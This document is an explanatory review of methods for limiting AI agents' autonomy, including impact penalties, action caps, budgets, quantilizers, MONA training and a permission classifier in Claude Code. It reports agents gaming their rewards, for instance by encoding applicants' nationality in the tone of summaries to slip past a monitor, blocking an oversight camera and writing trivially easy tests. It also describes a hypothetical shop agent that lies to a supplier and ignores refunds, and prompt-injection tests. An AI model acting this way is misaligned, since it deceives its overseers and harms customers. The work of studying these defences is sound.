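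When Turner and colleagues raised $\lambda$ far enough in SafeLife, the agent stopped moving. In the gridworlds, it never reached its goal when $\lambda$ was above 1. A designer might start with a high value and lower it until the agent does something useful. However, Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range can be very narrow, so lowering $\lambda$ by one step may take the agent straight from doing nothing to doing harm.

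### A penalty that adjusts itself

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) adjusts $\lambda$ while the agent works. It also replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from several evaluators, which may be smaller AI models or any other programs that return a number. In the shop, one evaluator could score each proposed action for honesty and another for its effect on customers.

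Let $q_i(a)$ be evaluator $i$'s score for an action $a$, and let $a_0$ be a cautious baseline action. The penalty adds up how far each of the $N$ evaluators' scores for the two actions differ:

$$\Delta(a) = |q_1(a) - q_1(a_0)| + \dots + |q_N(a) - q_N(a_0)|.$$

At step $t$ the agent takes the action with the highest value of $U(a) - \lambda_t \Delta(a)$, where $U$ is its own estimate of how useful the action is. Someone then observes the loss $\ell_t$, a number from 0 (no harm) to 1, and the system updates $\lambda$:

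$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha).$$

The target $\alpha$ is the average loss the owner will tolerate, and $\eta$ sets the size of each adjustment. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\eta = 0.1$, a loss of 1 raises $\lambda$ by 0.095 and a harmless step lowers it by 0.005, so it takes 19 harmless steps to reverse the increase.

Overman and Bayati proved that after $n$ steps the average loss satisfies

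$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \ell_t \le \alpha + \frac{(\bar\lambda - \lambda_0)/\eta + 1}{n}.$$

$\lambda_0$ is the starting value, and $\bar\lambda$ is the level at which the penalty outweighs any gain in usefulness, so the agent always chooses the baseline action. The proof assumes that this action causes no loss. Losses therefore stop once $\lambda$ reaches $\bar\lambda$, and $\lambda$ cannot rise any further, so it never exceeds $\bar\lambda + \eta$. Because every loss above the target raises $\lambda$, this ceiling also limits how far total losses can exceed the target.

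Suppose $\bar\lambda = 1$, $\lambda_0 = 0$, $\eta = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 0.05$. The numerator is then $1/0.1 + 1 = 11$, which is the largest possible excess in total loss, however long the agent runs:

| Steps | Loss allowed by the target | Possible excess | Bound on the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 11 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 11 | 6.1% |

Over a short run, the bound is more than three times the target. Starting cautiously, with $\lambda_0 = 1$, reduces the possible excess to 1 and the bound for 100 steps to 6 per cent. The agent would get less done at first, since it would begin by taking only the baseline action.

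### Results in text games

MACHIAVELLI is a collection of text adventures in which a player often does better by lying, stealing or betraying someone. Overman and Bayati had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate how useful each of about five options was at every step. Five evaluators running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, scored the options for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. The baseline action was the option with the fewest ethical violations, and the loss was the number of violations beyond that minimum. Each setting had ten runs of 100 steps in each of two games:

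| Setting | *Hero of Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | *Pendragon Rising*: violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline action | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

The violation rates stayed close to or below their targets. The 15 per cent target did not reduce the reward in the first game, but reduced it by about a fifth in the second. A shop could resemble either game, depending on how much of its profit comes from things the evaluators dislike.

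Two features of the experiment make it easier than running a shop. Separate calls to Sonnet 4.5 labelled the violations for every option, so the system could always identify the mildest one. Nobody could give a shop agent such a label for every email. The losses were also counts, so an option with three more violations than the mildest one had a loss of 3. The theorem assumes losses no greater than 1, so it doesn't strictly cover the games.

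Overman and Bayati also compared their method with AUP at a fixed $\lambda$. An agent had to cross a grid without harming wildlife, which was plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. The adjusting agent earned a reward of 70 and the fixed agent 62, with almost the same rate of harm (22.9 per cent of steps against 22.5). On a sample summer route, the adjusting agent did less harm than the fixed one. On a winter route it did more (55 units against 19), because it explored 36 squares while the fixed agent waited for long periods and visited only 19.

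Overman and Bayati consider this the right trade-off, since the extra exploration brings more reward when there is less wildlife to harm. But the target also works like a budget. Each harmless step lowers $\lambda$, so a long quiet period makes the agent bolder. The designer should stop $\lambda$ from falling below 0, because a negative value would reward the agent for actions that alarm the evaluators.

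### When doing nothing is harmful

Every version of the penalty depends on its baseline, and inaction isn't always safe. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a motorway, where doing nothing would probably cause a crash. A milder example is the shop agent leaving 60 refund requests unanswered. Under AUP with a do-nothing baseline, ignoring an email incurs no penalty at any $\lambda$, while paying the refund incurs one because it changes the shop's cash.

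One reply is to choose a better baseline. A driving agent's baseline could be to follow the road, and the shop agent's could be to pay valid refunds and leave everything else alone. This would work for refunds, but the owner would have to write a sensible default for each of the agent's duties. Lindner and colleagues consider the general problem unsolved for tasks that need continuous control.

In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) reply instead that a baseline only has to represent what happens by default, because the agent doesn't cause those outcomes, so they aren't its side effects. This is reasonable for a robot passing a stranger's vase, but much less convincing for an agent that has taken over a mailbox, since customers get no answer unless the agent sends one.

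Overman and Bayati's proof needs a baseline action that does no harm. The closest equivalent in a shop is probably passing the decision to the owner, but a cautious agent would then take up a lot of the owner's time.

Stuart Armstrong first noticed another way for a baseline to fail, which is described on Arbital. Suppose two agents share a job and either would finish it alone if the other stopped. Each agent's inaction would change almost nothing, so each calculates that its impact is tiny, even if together they transform the shop. The owner could measure the two agents' combined impact, but an agent might set up a backup that the owner doesn't know about.

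### Undoing what the principal wanted

A penalty for changing the world can give an agent a reason to undo its own good work. One agent rescued a vase from a conveyor belt, collected its reward, and then put the vase back. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing (the inaction baseline), so an intact vase kept adding to the penalty until the agent let it break. Arbital describes a hypothetical system that cures cancer and then kills enough people to keep the death rate the same.

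The stepwise baseline solves this problem because it compares each action only with skipping that action. Once the vase is safe, doing nothing leaves it safe and incurs no penalty. But this also removes the agent's reason to prevent delayed harm from its own earlier actions. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase unless the agent closes the door. The agent incurs the penalty for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. By then the broken vase is the default outcome, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty.

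They therefore went back to comparing the world with one in which the agent had never acted, although their earlier work favoured the stepwise version. To stop the agent from undoing its task, they proposed rewarding it for as long as the task remains complete. Lindner and colleagues object that these rewards could outweigh the penalty for new side effects and would give the agent a reason to resist being switched off. Many tasks also have no point at which they are complete.

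Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal diagram to separate the consequences of the goal, which the agent should leave in place, from all other effects, which it may undo. So far the idea covers only tasks with a definite goal state. An agent following it would close the door after a trip to the shops, but a task like raising profit for six months has no such state.

### Effects the measure misses

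A penalty discourages only the changes it counts. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that runs a chemical plant under a penalty on the mass of waste it releases. The agent may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a larger amount of harmless waste. Raising $\lambda$ doesn't help, because the agent keeps preferring the toxic reaction until the penalty is so high that the agent shuts down the plant.

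The shop agent's false quote to its supplier is a similar case. The lie gets the shop a lower price but doesn't change its stock or customers, so a measure based on stock and customers would give the lie a small penalty.

The obvious reply is to measure what people care about. An honesty evaluator would probably score the false quote very differently from the baseline action. But this gives up part of the original appeal of low impact, which was that nobody had to list everything that matters. Building such evaluators is still less work than writing a rule for every case, since one honesty evaluator can cover lies to suppliers, customers and the tax office.

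Overman and Bayati calculate how good the evaluators need to be. Let $B$ be the most that any action can exceed the baseline action in usefulness, and let $\kappa$ be the smallest penalty $\Delta$ for any harmful action. The agent then avoids every harmful action if

$$\lambda \ge \frac{B}{\kappa}.$$

If $B = 5$ and the evaluators' scores for every harmful action differ from the baseline by at least 10 points in total, $\lambda = 0.5$ is enough. If the scores for one harmful action differ by only 0.1 in total, $\lambda$ must be 50, and the agent will give up many harmless actions as well. If the evaluators give a harmful action the same scores as the baseline, no value of $\lambda$ will stop it.

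The penalty also discourages beneficial side effects. Because it uses absolute differences, it penalizes an action that the evaluators rate far above the baseline as heavily as one they rate equally far below it. The chemical plant's agent would have a reason not to capture carbon dioxide even if it could do so for free.

### Worlds too large to observe

In a gridworld, a program can list every state and calculate exactly what would have happened without the agent. The shop agent can't calculate this exactly because it doesn't know what its competitors plan or which customers are about to leave. Its market is also sensitive to small changes. Rivals may respond to a single price cut, and within weeks thousands of prices could differ from the baseline.

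Lindner and colleagues explain that an impact penalty then tends to fail in one of two ways. If $\lambda$ is high, every action is penalized so heavily that the agent does nothing. If $\lambda$ is low enough for the agent to work, the penalty can't separate real damage from ordinary disturbances. Arbital adds that if every action already has the maximum impact, the penalty no longer affects which one the agent chooses. This problem might appear only once an agent is capable enough to notice how far its effects spread, so a design could pass its early tests and fail later.

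Coarser measurements help somewhat. An agent that tracks total demand won't count each customer who buys on Tuesday instead of Monday as a change. Lindner and colleagues also recommend comparing probabilities rather than particular outcomes. If the chance of the shop closing this year is 2 per cent with or without a price cut, the cut has little impact on closure, even though every later sale may differ in some detail. They knew of no working version of this idea when they wrote.

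Both methods still rely on the agent's model of the world. *Low impact agency* (2023) points out that this model changes as the agent learns, which could break an impact measure built on the old model. An agent might also tamper with its model so that its actions appear to have less impact. In 2020 Turner and colleagues noted that nobody had yet evaluated AUP in partially observable settings.

Overman and Bayati's bound avoids some of these difficulties. It holds for any sequence of states, even one that an adversary chooses, and doesn't require the agent to forecast anything, but someone has to observe the harm. If losses are observed up to $D$ steps late, the bound rises by $D/n$. In the earlier example with 1,000 steps, a delay of up to 100 steps would raise it from 6.1 to 16.1 per cent. Random errors in judging the losses mostly cancel out over time, but an observer who consistently understates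 them by 0.1 could permanently add up to 10 percentage points.

The cancelled advertising is harder to handle because the harm from cancelling it appears only after the agent's six months are over. Until then, the system would record the cancellation as harmless and lower $\lambda$.

### A good average and a rare disaster

The bound limits average loss, which can stay low even if one step is disastrous. Since no loss can exceed 1, a payment that empties the shop's account counts the same as 20 small mistakes with a loss of 0.05 each. A disaster that occurs once in 10,000 steps adds only 0.01 percentage points to the average. The adjustment to $\lambda$ also comes after the loss, too late to stop the payment.

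Setting the target to zero doesn't solve this. With the same starting values, the bound would still allow a total loss of 11, and any one of those losses could be the payment that ruins the shop. With a target of zero, $\lambda$ could also only rise, so after repeated mistakes the agent would eventually be able to take only the baseline action.

Overman and Bayati accept that their method is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes and say it should complement checks on individual actions. An impact measure could help choose which actions to check. Arbital suggests using one to show an agent's operators every large effect of a plan, in order of size, and Lindner and colleagues propose that a high penalty could prompt the agent to ask for feedback. The shop agent would then have to ask before sending a payment that could empty the account, however good its record had been. These checks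 would still miss a disaster that the agent failed to predict.

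## Can limits on steps, time and optimisation bound a plan?

An impact penalty requires a person or model to judge the effects of an agent's actions. Counting the actions is much simpler. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (Osogami, 2025) proposes that regulators set an autonomy limit, a cap on the number of actions an agent may take before a person must step in.

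The cap rises one action at a time. Agents may take $T$ actions in a row once there is enough evidence that all sequences of $T-1$ actions carry very low risk. For example, if sequences of 99 actions have proved very safe, agents may take 100. If those go well for a certain period, regulators can treat sequences of 100 as very safe too and allow 101. Osogami is concerned with human extinction and irreversible global catastrophes. A shop agent is unlikely to cause either, but the same reasoning applies to smaller harms.

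### Why count actions?

Existing rules are often based on the amount of computation. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Osogami considers training computation an inadequate measure for agents that gain much of their ability by reasoning while they work. Counting the computation used after training is difficult, because an agent can store the results of one run and reuse them in another, and several people can run the same agent without knowing about each other. Some agents also keep learning after release, which makes training hard to separate from use.

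Checking an agent's actions is easier than checking whether the world is in a dangerous state, because nobody can observe the whole state of the world or list the signs that a catastrophe is coming. Developers choose the set of possible actions when they build an agent, and the agent can record each one it takes. Developers can also leave out any action that is dangerous by itself, such as launching a nuclear weapon. The remaining danger comes from combinations of actions that are harmless individually.

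Because the rule does not depend on the state of the world, it has to be strict. Ten payments of £100 are harmless when the shop has £5,000 in the bank, but leave nothing for wages when it has £1,000. Osogami wants a permitted sequence to be acceptable from any starting state that normally occurs, so if the shop sometimes has only £1,000 when wages are due, the rule would forbid the ten payments even when it has £5,000.

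Under one version of the scheme, developers would send a regulator a list of the actions the agent may take by itself, the autonomy limit, and evidence that sequences of actions shorter than the limit are safe. For the shop agent, they might list 20 actions such as "send an email" and "change a price", set a limit of 50, and supply records of many runs of up to 49 actions.

They would also have to say what they count. Osogami suggests counting actions that affect the outside world, not the words the agent generates while it reasons. Even then, if the shop agent may run a program, a single action can change 4,000 prices. Osogami answers that an agent isn't ready for use if its actions are too open-ended for anyone to establish that each one is safe. This rule would exclude many existing agents. Of the ten AutoGen applications that Cihon, Stein and colleagues inspected, eight could run any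 code.

### Do safe short sequences make longer ones safe?

An agent with 20 possible actions at each step has $20^{10}$, or about $10^{13}$, possible sequences of ten actions. Before allowing 11 actions, a regulator needs evidence that all of these sequences are very safe. Testing them at one per second would take more than 300,000 years, so the evidence has to come from a sample.

Suppose a developer tests a million randomly chosen sequences and none causes harm. The developer can then be 95 per cent confident that no more than about three sequences in a million are dangerous. But among $10^{13}$ sequences, that still allows up to about 30 million dangerous ones. An agent searching for profit also doesn't choose at random, and it may find a dangerous sequence because that sequence is unusually profitable. Records of real use are better evidence because they show which sequences agents actually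 choose, but a new model may choose differently.

The step from $T-1$ to $T$ also has a gap. Osogami calls a sequence "strongly acceptable" if every sequence close enough to it is acceptable, and in the simplest version two sequences are close if their lengths differ by one. The step therefore holds by definition if the shorter sequences are strongly acceptable, but this is hard to show, because a record of shorter sequences that did no harm doesn't establish that one more action would also have been harmless.

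*From Thinker to Society* (2026) gives an example with only two actions. A banking agent may read a customer's transaction history and may send emails, but it leaks the data if it emails the history to a stranger. Observing each action safely on its own, however many times, would not have revealed this risk. Osogami assumes that after a safe sequence of actions, any single further action is also safe, and acknowledges that only empirical studies can show whether this holds. The assumption fails in the banking example because, once the agent has read the history, its next action could be to email it to a stranger.

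The limit still provides some protection. An agent limited to 50 actions can't carry out a 1,000-action plan on its own, and the number of dangerous action sequences grows with their length. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that content filters and refusals work best against a single harmful request and much less well when harm emerges over a long series of actions. A cap on length therefore addresses a weakness of the usual safeguards. It will also slow the spread of autonomous agents, as Osogami intends.

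When the shop agent reaches its limit, it may consult the owner and continue under careful supervision. But if the owner clicks "continue" without looking, the agent gets another 50 actions, and it can carry out a six-month plan in blocks of 50.

### Work split among several agents

An agent with a limit of 50 actions could pass work to nine others with the same limit, and together they could take 500. To prevent this, Osogami proposes counting all the agents' actions together in an "action graph", which records the actions and how they depend on each other. A graph of $N$ actions is acceptable if all graphs of $N-1$ actions are strongly acceptable. If one controller directs the agents, it can keep the count, but otherwise the agents have to report their actions to each other.

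Gathering evidence is even harder with more than one agent. If two agents take five actions each, their actions can interleave in 252 orders, which raises the number of possible sequences from $10^{13}$ to about $2.6 \times 10^{15}$.

Osogami has no solution for agents that collaborate by chance. Suppose two rival shops use pricing agents that each raise prices whenever the other does. Customers pay more, as they would under a cartel, but the agents have never exchanged a message and neither developer has any reason to count the other's actions. A regulator with both sets of records could reconstruct the graph later, but would first have to suspect that the two shops' prices were linked.

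### Budgets for money, time and access

An owner can limit spending as well as steps. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a research system in which two agents got stuck asking each other for clarification. Nobody noticed for 11 days, and the loop cost $47,000. The system had no spending limit and no rule for when to stop.

They propose giving every agent a contract that sets out its task, its tools, its budgets, a time limit and the conditions for success. If $c_i(t)$ is how much of resource $i$ the agent has used by time $t$, and $b_i$ is the budget for it, then

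$$c_i(t) \le b_i \quad \text{for every } i.$$

The contract ends when the agent uses up any one of its budgets, even if others remain. Any budget an agent gives a helper comes out of its own, so it can't escape a £500 limit by hiring two helpers with £500 each. In Ye and Tan's experiments, no delegated budget exceeded the parent agent's, and contracts cut the text that models processed in repetitive workflows by 90 per cent.

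Software has to enforce these limits. Ye and Tan cite research in which language models often exceeded a tight budget stated only in their instructions. All eight agent frameworks they compared let developers limit the number of rounds and the running time, but none offered cost budgets or rules for sharing a budget among agents.

Budgets would have stopped the $47,000 loop, but they do much less to stop a plan that costs little and finishes quickly. Suppose the shop agent has the limits below and tries to raise profit in the three ways described earlier: it ignores 60 requests for a £25 refund, invents a competitor's offer to get a discount from the supplier, and cancels the advertising.

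| Limit | Harmful plan | Paying the refunds |
|---|---|---|
| 50 actions before the owner steps in | 2 actions (one email, one cancellation) | 60 actions |
| £500 of spending a week | £0 | £1,500 |
| One hour of running time a day | A few minutes | Perhaps an hour |
| Access to email, payments and the advertising account | Within its access | Within its access |

The harmful plan stays well within every limit and adds £5,500 to the recorded profit. Treating the customers honestly would break two of the limits, so the agent would have to spread it over three weeks. Budgets limit effort and spending, and cheating often takes less of both. An owner could exempt refunds from the spending limit, but exemptions only cover the duties the owner remembers to include.

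Limits on access are more selective. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) suggests letting a system inspect records without changing them, or recommend actions for somebody else to carry out. The shop agent could not cancel the advertising if it could only view the advertising account. But preventing the false quote this way would mean taking away the agent's email. The analysis adds that restricting autonomy leaves other dangers, since a harmful user can exploit a system with little autonomy and a well-meaning user can follow its bad advice.

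### Good enough instead of best

The harmful plan is attractive because the agent is looking for the highest possible profit. Another approach is to limit how hard the agent searches. Yudkowsky's *Limited AGI* describes the principle as "don't run the search", rather than running it and making sure it returns the right answer.

The oldest way to limit optimisation is satisficing, which means accepting any option that is good enough. The economist Herbert Simon argued that people with limited time and knowledge have to make decisions this way. Ye and Tan build satisficing into their contracts by setting a minimum quality. In one of their examples, an agent that reviews code has to find at least 80 per cent of the problems and doesn't have to keep looking for the rest.

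Satisficing doesn't specify which of the good enough options to take. Better photographs can meet a target of 5 per cent more profit, but so can the false quote. An agent that prefers the least effort might even choose the false quote first, because it takes only one email.

An agent that settles for a 95 per cent chance of success, as the repaired broomstick does, has no reason for excess in the task as a whole, but it may still pursue part of the task without limit. For example, a subprogram that checks the accounts may keep checking them indefinitely. Yudkowsky therefore wants an AI to attempt only a bounded amount at every level of its internal organisation. This is hard to arrange because more money and better reasoning help with almost any subtask, so designers would have to remove the incentive to acquire them in many places.

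### Quantilizers

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way to choose among good options while limiting the expected harm. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), describes the kind of failure the method was meant to prevent, in which an AI tries to make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash.

A quantilizer starts from a distribution of ordinary actions, such as those human managers take. It ranks them by how well they serve its goal, keeps the best fraction $q$ and picks one of these at random. With $q = 0.1$, it chooses from the best tenth. With $q = 1$, it imitates the managers, and as $q$ approaches 0, it becomes a maximiser restricted to actions a manager might take.

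The guarantee follows from one observation. Cutting the options down to a fraction $q$ makes each remaining option at most $1/q$ times as likely as before. If $D(a)$ is the ordinary probability of action $a$ and $Q(a)$ is the quantilizer's, then $Q(a) \le D(a)/q$. For any harm $c(a)$ that is never negative,

$$E_Q[c] = \sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \le \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a) = \frac{1}{q}E_D[c].$$

Nobody has to know which actions are harmful. It is enough that ordinary behaviour does little harm on average.

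Suppose shop managers choose among 1,000 plans with equal probability, and one of these plans would do £50,000 of damage that doesn't show up in the accounts. The expected harm of ordinary behaviour is then £50. The profits in this table are invented, and the last column subtracts the worst possible expected harm from them:

| Share of plans the agent picks from | Average recorded profit | Highest expected harm | Guaranteed value |
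|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | £1,000 | £50 | £950 |
| Best 100 ($q = 0.1$) | £2,000 | £500 | £1,500 |
| Best 10 ($q = 0.01$) | £2,500 | £5,000 | −£2,500 |
| The single best | £2,600 | £50,000 | −£47,400 |

Choosing from the best tenth gives the best guarantee here. An owner who looked only at recorded profit would be tempted to keep lowering $q$, and would see profit rise steadily until the £50,000 loss occurred. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes this objection to quantilizers, and also raises the question of where a trustworthy distribution of ordinary actions would come from.

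Sampling plans from a language model gives a rough version of this limit. If a model drafts ten plans and the software picks the one with the highest expected profit, any given plan is at most ten times as likely to be chosen as it is to appear in a single draft. The expected harm is therefore at most ten times that of an average draft. However, the drafts come from the model rather than from honest managers, and some models lied to suppliers without much prompting in Andon Labs' simulated businesses, so ten times the harm of an average draft may still be a lot.

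The guarantee also assumes that the hidden effects of ordinary actions can't be very good. Suppose half of the managers' plans gain £1,000 of customer goodwill that the accounts don't show, and the other half lose £1,000 of it. The average hidden effect is zero, so ordinary behaviour looks harmless. But if the most profitable tenth of plans all come from the half that annoys customers, the quantilizer loses £1,000 every time, with no hidden gains to balance the losses. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves that the guarantee disappears if hidden gains and losses are both unlimited, in which case only pure imitation still has one.

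### Quantilizing a plan with many steps

A plan with several steps causes a more serious problem. If the agent quantilizes each step separately, it can make every step up to $1/q$ times as likely, so a particular sequence of $n$ steps becomes up to

$$\left(\frac{1}{q}\right)^n$$

times as likely. For $q = 0.1$ and five steps, that is 100,000. A harmful sequence that ordinary managers would follow once in 10 million attempts could happen once in 100.

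This worst case requires harm that depends on a combination of steps, like reading the bank records and then emailing them. If each step is a separate decision and the harms add up, the total expected harm is still at most $1/q$ times the ordinary amount. But a limit on long plans is meant to control harm from combinations of steps.

The agent could instead quantilize once, by sampling complete plans and choosing from the best tenth. The bound would then be 10, however many steps the plan has. This works for a spring sale that the agent can plan in advance, but works poorly for an open-ended plan, because the agent would have to decide at the start how to respond to every supplier and competitor for six months. If it chose a new plan every week, the bounds would multiply again.

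### Do quantilizers work in practice?

Carey tested quantilizers in three simple games where the agent's score was a poor guide to what the designer wanted. In one, a simulated one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward, but its score measured how far it leaned forward. An agent trained to maximise the score leaned over and fell. In another, a car had to get out of a valley but earned points for being far to the right, so the maximiser stayed on the right-hand hill. The third was video pinball, where the ball can earn points indefinitely by bouncing between two bumpers, without any real play.

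The quantilizers learned by imitating the highest-scoring human attempts. By the designer's standard, they did better than the maximisers in all three games, but they clearly beat plain imitation only at hopping, with $q = 0.01$. Larger values of $q$ gained little there, and in the other two games quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Only pinball met the conditions of the guarantee, so the results didn't match the theory well. This may be partly because the agents had only a sample of human play and learned to copy it imperfectly.

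An author replying to readers of the research group Forethought said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem for larger systems. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its restraint when it builds another agent, so a shop agent might delegate pricing to a maximiser.

Mild optimisation may not remove the incentive to gain resources either. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends earlier results about perfect maximisers to a range of other decision rules, including quantilization. But the analysis starts from a uniform distribution over possible outcomes. If the distribution is instead based on what ordinary shop managers do, and they rarely try to take over the bank account, the quantilizer will rarely try it too.

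### Training on one step at a time

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind apply the limit earlier, while a model is still learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning, the kind of training that reinforces whatever scores well, credits an action with everything that follows it, so an agent can learn to do something useless or harmful now because it makes a large reward possible later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call this multi-step reward hacking. Their method, whose name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, removes the later rewards and puts an overseer's judgement in their place:

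| Training method | What the agent maximises at step $t$ |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | $r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T$ |
| MONA | $r_t + r^A_t$ |

Here $r_t$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A_t$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The agent optimises over a short horizon, but the overseer's approval accounts for later effects, so the agent can still learn long plans if the overseer can foresee where each step leads.

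In the advertising example, ordinary training would teach the agent to cancel because costs were lower for six months. With MONA, an overseer rates the cancellation before anyone sees the results. If the overseer expects the shop to lose customers, the rating is low, and the later savings don't count towards the agent's reward. MONA is closely related to Christiano's idea of approval-directed agents, but it is a training method and has been tested.

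### Three experiments

In the first experiment, a small language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code that had to pass them. A judge checked that the tests were correct but not that they were thorough. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct tests that were very easy to pass, and then wrote poor code. Its measured score was high, but it did badly on a separate set of good tests. With MONA, the model had a lower measured score but wrote better code. Both methods used the same rewards, so the difference came from how many steps ahead the training optimised.

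In another experiment, the model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decided from its own summary whether to lend. Farquhar and colleagues had built the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the correct answer. The ordinary agent learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary. For the same income and expenses, it described a Welsh applicant favourably and an English one with suspicion. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never detected this. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, while the MONA agent's stayed at about the best level possible without knowing the nationality.

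In the last experiment, an agent in a small grid had to push one box into a hole while a camera monitored it. The game ended as soon as the camera detected a box going in. An agent trained to look far enough ahead blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes. Farquhar and colleagues varied how many steps ahead the agent was trained to look, and found that a longer horizon made this cheating more likely. When they made the overseer's approval less accurate, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. But even with very inaccurate approval, they could find a horizon at which it performed strongly and didn't cheat.

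### What MONA costs and what it misses

An agent trained with MONA can't learn a good strategy if its overseer doesn't recognise it as good. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that looked like a blunder to expert players and turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have made this move difficult or impossible to learn. They don't recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, whose errors people could usually detect and correct, but expect it to matter more for systems whose plans people can't evaluate.

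MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming experiment, a model could still write code that checks for the expected tests and returns memorised answers. The shop agent's false quote is one email, so MONA would discourage it only if the overseer knew that the competitor's offer didn't exist. The agent also has an incentive to make each step look better to the overseer than it is. Developers therefore have to choose steps small enough that an overseer can judge each one accurately and no single step can do unacceptable damage.

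The approval must come from a prediction, not from the results. When Farquhar and colleagues based it on what a second, fixed model did with the loan summaries, the agent learned to pass the nationality to that model through their tone, and the cheating returned. This requirement is awkward for a business, which would naturally judge a decision by waiting to see whether it made money. MONA also doesn't limit how long an agent runs after training. It removes a reason to learn harmful long plans, but a model might have learned one elsewhere.

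The outcome then depends on the quality of the overseer. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examined this in the grid with the camera. In the original data, an agent with ordinary training cheated 91.5 per cent of the time, while one trained with MONA and perfect approval did the task properly 99.9 per cent of the time and never cheated. Heath replaced the perfect approval with simple models that had learned to predict whether an action led to proper or improper behaviour. The best agent trained this way also never cheated, but it did the task properly only 11.9 per cent of the time.

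An agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat, so the zero may not mean much. Heath's training runs were also hundreds of times shorter than the originals, and most settings had only one run. With longer training, the agent might learn to do the task or go back to blocking the camera.

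## Does consent or measurement limit autonomy better?

The closest thing to a direct comparison comes from Anthropic, which had a product decision to defend. By default, its Claude Code used to ask for approval before running a command or changing a file. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that this led people to stop paying close attention to what they approved. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, a program called a classifier checks whether each action is safe, in place of the user. It is meant to block anything irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own environment.

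### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a trial with 1,053 paid testers recruited by a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt did not run the dangerous command.

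The testers refused the command 13.6 per cent of the time, while auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, and the rest of the pattern follows by subtraction:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

If the testers had reviewed every command that auto mode let through, they would have raised the number stopped from 937 to 943, or from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. They refused about 15 per cent of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5 per cent of those it missed. Six refusals are too few to prove much, but the commands that auto mode missed may also have been harder for people to catch. If so, a second check by a bored person adds very little.

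Testers' attention also fell during a session. They refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early on and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, whereas auto mode's rate stayed flat.

People did far better in Yan's experiment, where those asked to approve every action refused about 60 per cent of the unnecessary requests. But seven of Yan's 18 requests were unnecessary, while Anthropic's testers saw one bad request in a run of ordinary ones, which is closer to what a shop owner would face.

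The announcement also reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. That figure comes from ordinary use, not from the trial, and most of those prompts were probably harmless. Users reject 39 per cent of Claude's plans, so they seem to engage more with a plan than with a single command, though they may reject a plan because they dislike the approach and not because they noticed any danger. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, so for those users the alternative to auto mode was no check at all.

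### Limits of the trial

Anthropic built the classifier, paid for the study and sells the product, and auto mode lets its agents run longer without interruption. The testers were also not working on their own code, so a mistake would not have harmed them.

Anthropic also reports no false-alarm rate from the trial, which is a more serious gap because a classifier that blocked every command would have caught all the dangerous ones. Auto mode doesn't block everything, since only about 10 per cent of recent sessions at Gusto, an Anthropic customer, included a blocked action. But we can't tell from that figure how many of those blocks were right.

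Evidence from real use agrees with the trial but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, and people who prefer manual approval may do different work. The harm ratings also came from a model. The comparison could change if the safety systems flag sessions at different rates in the two modes.

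Two outside companies tested the system. Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding work, and after Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on them fell from 12 to 7 per cent. Trajectory Labs hid malicious instructions in material that the agents would read, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. Nearly all of the resistance in this second test came from the models themselves, since only 0.09 per cent of attacks succeeded when the latest Claude models ran with no permission checks.

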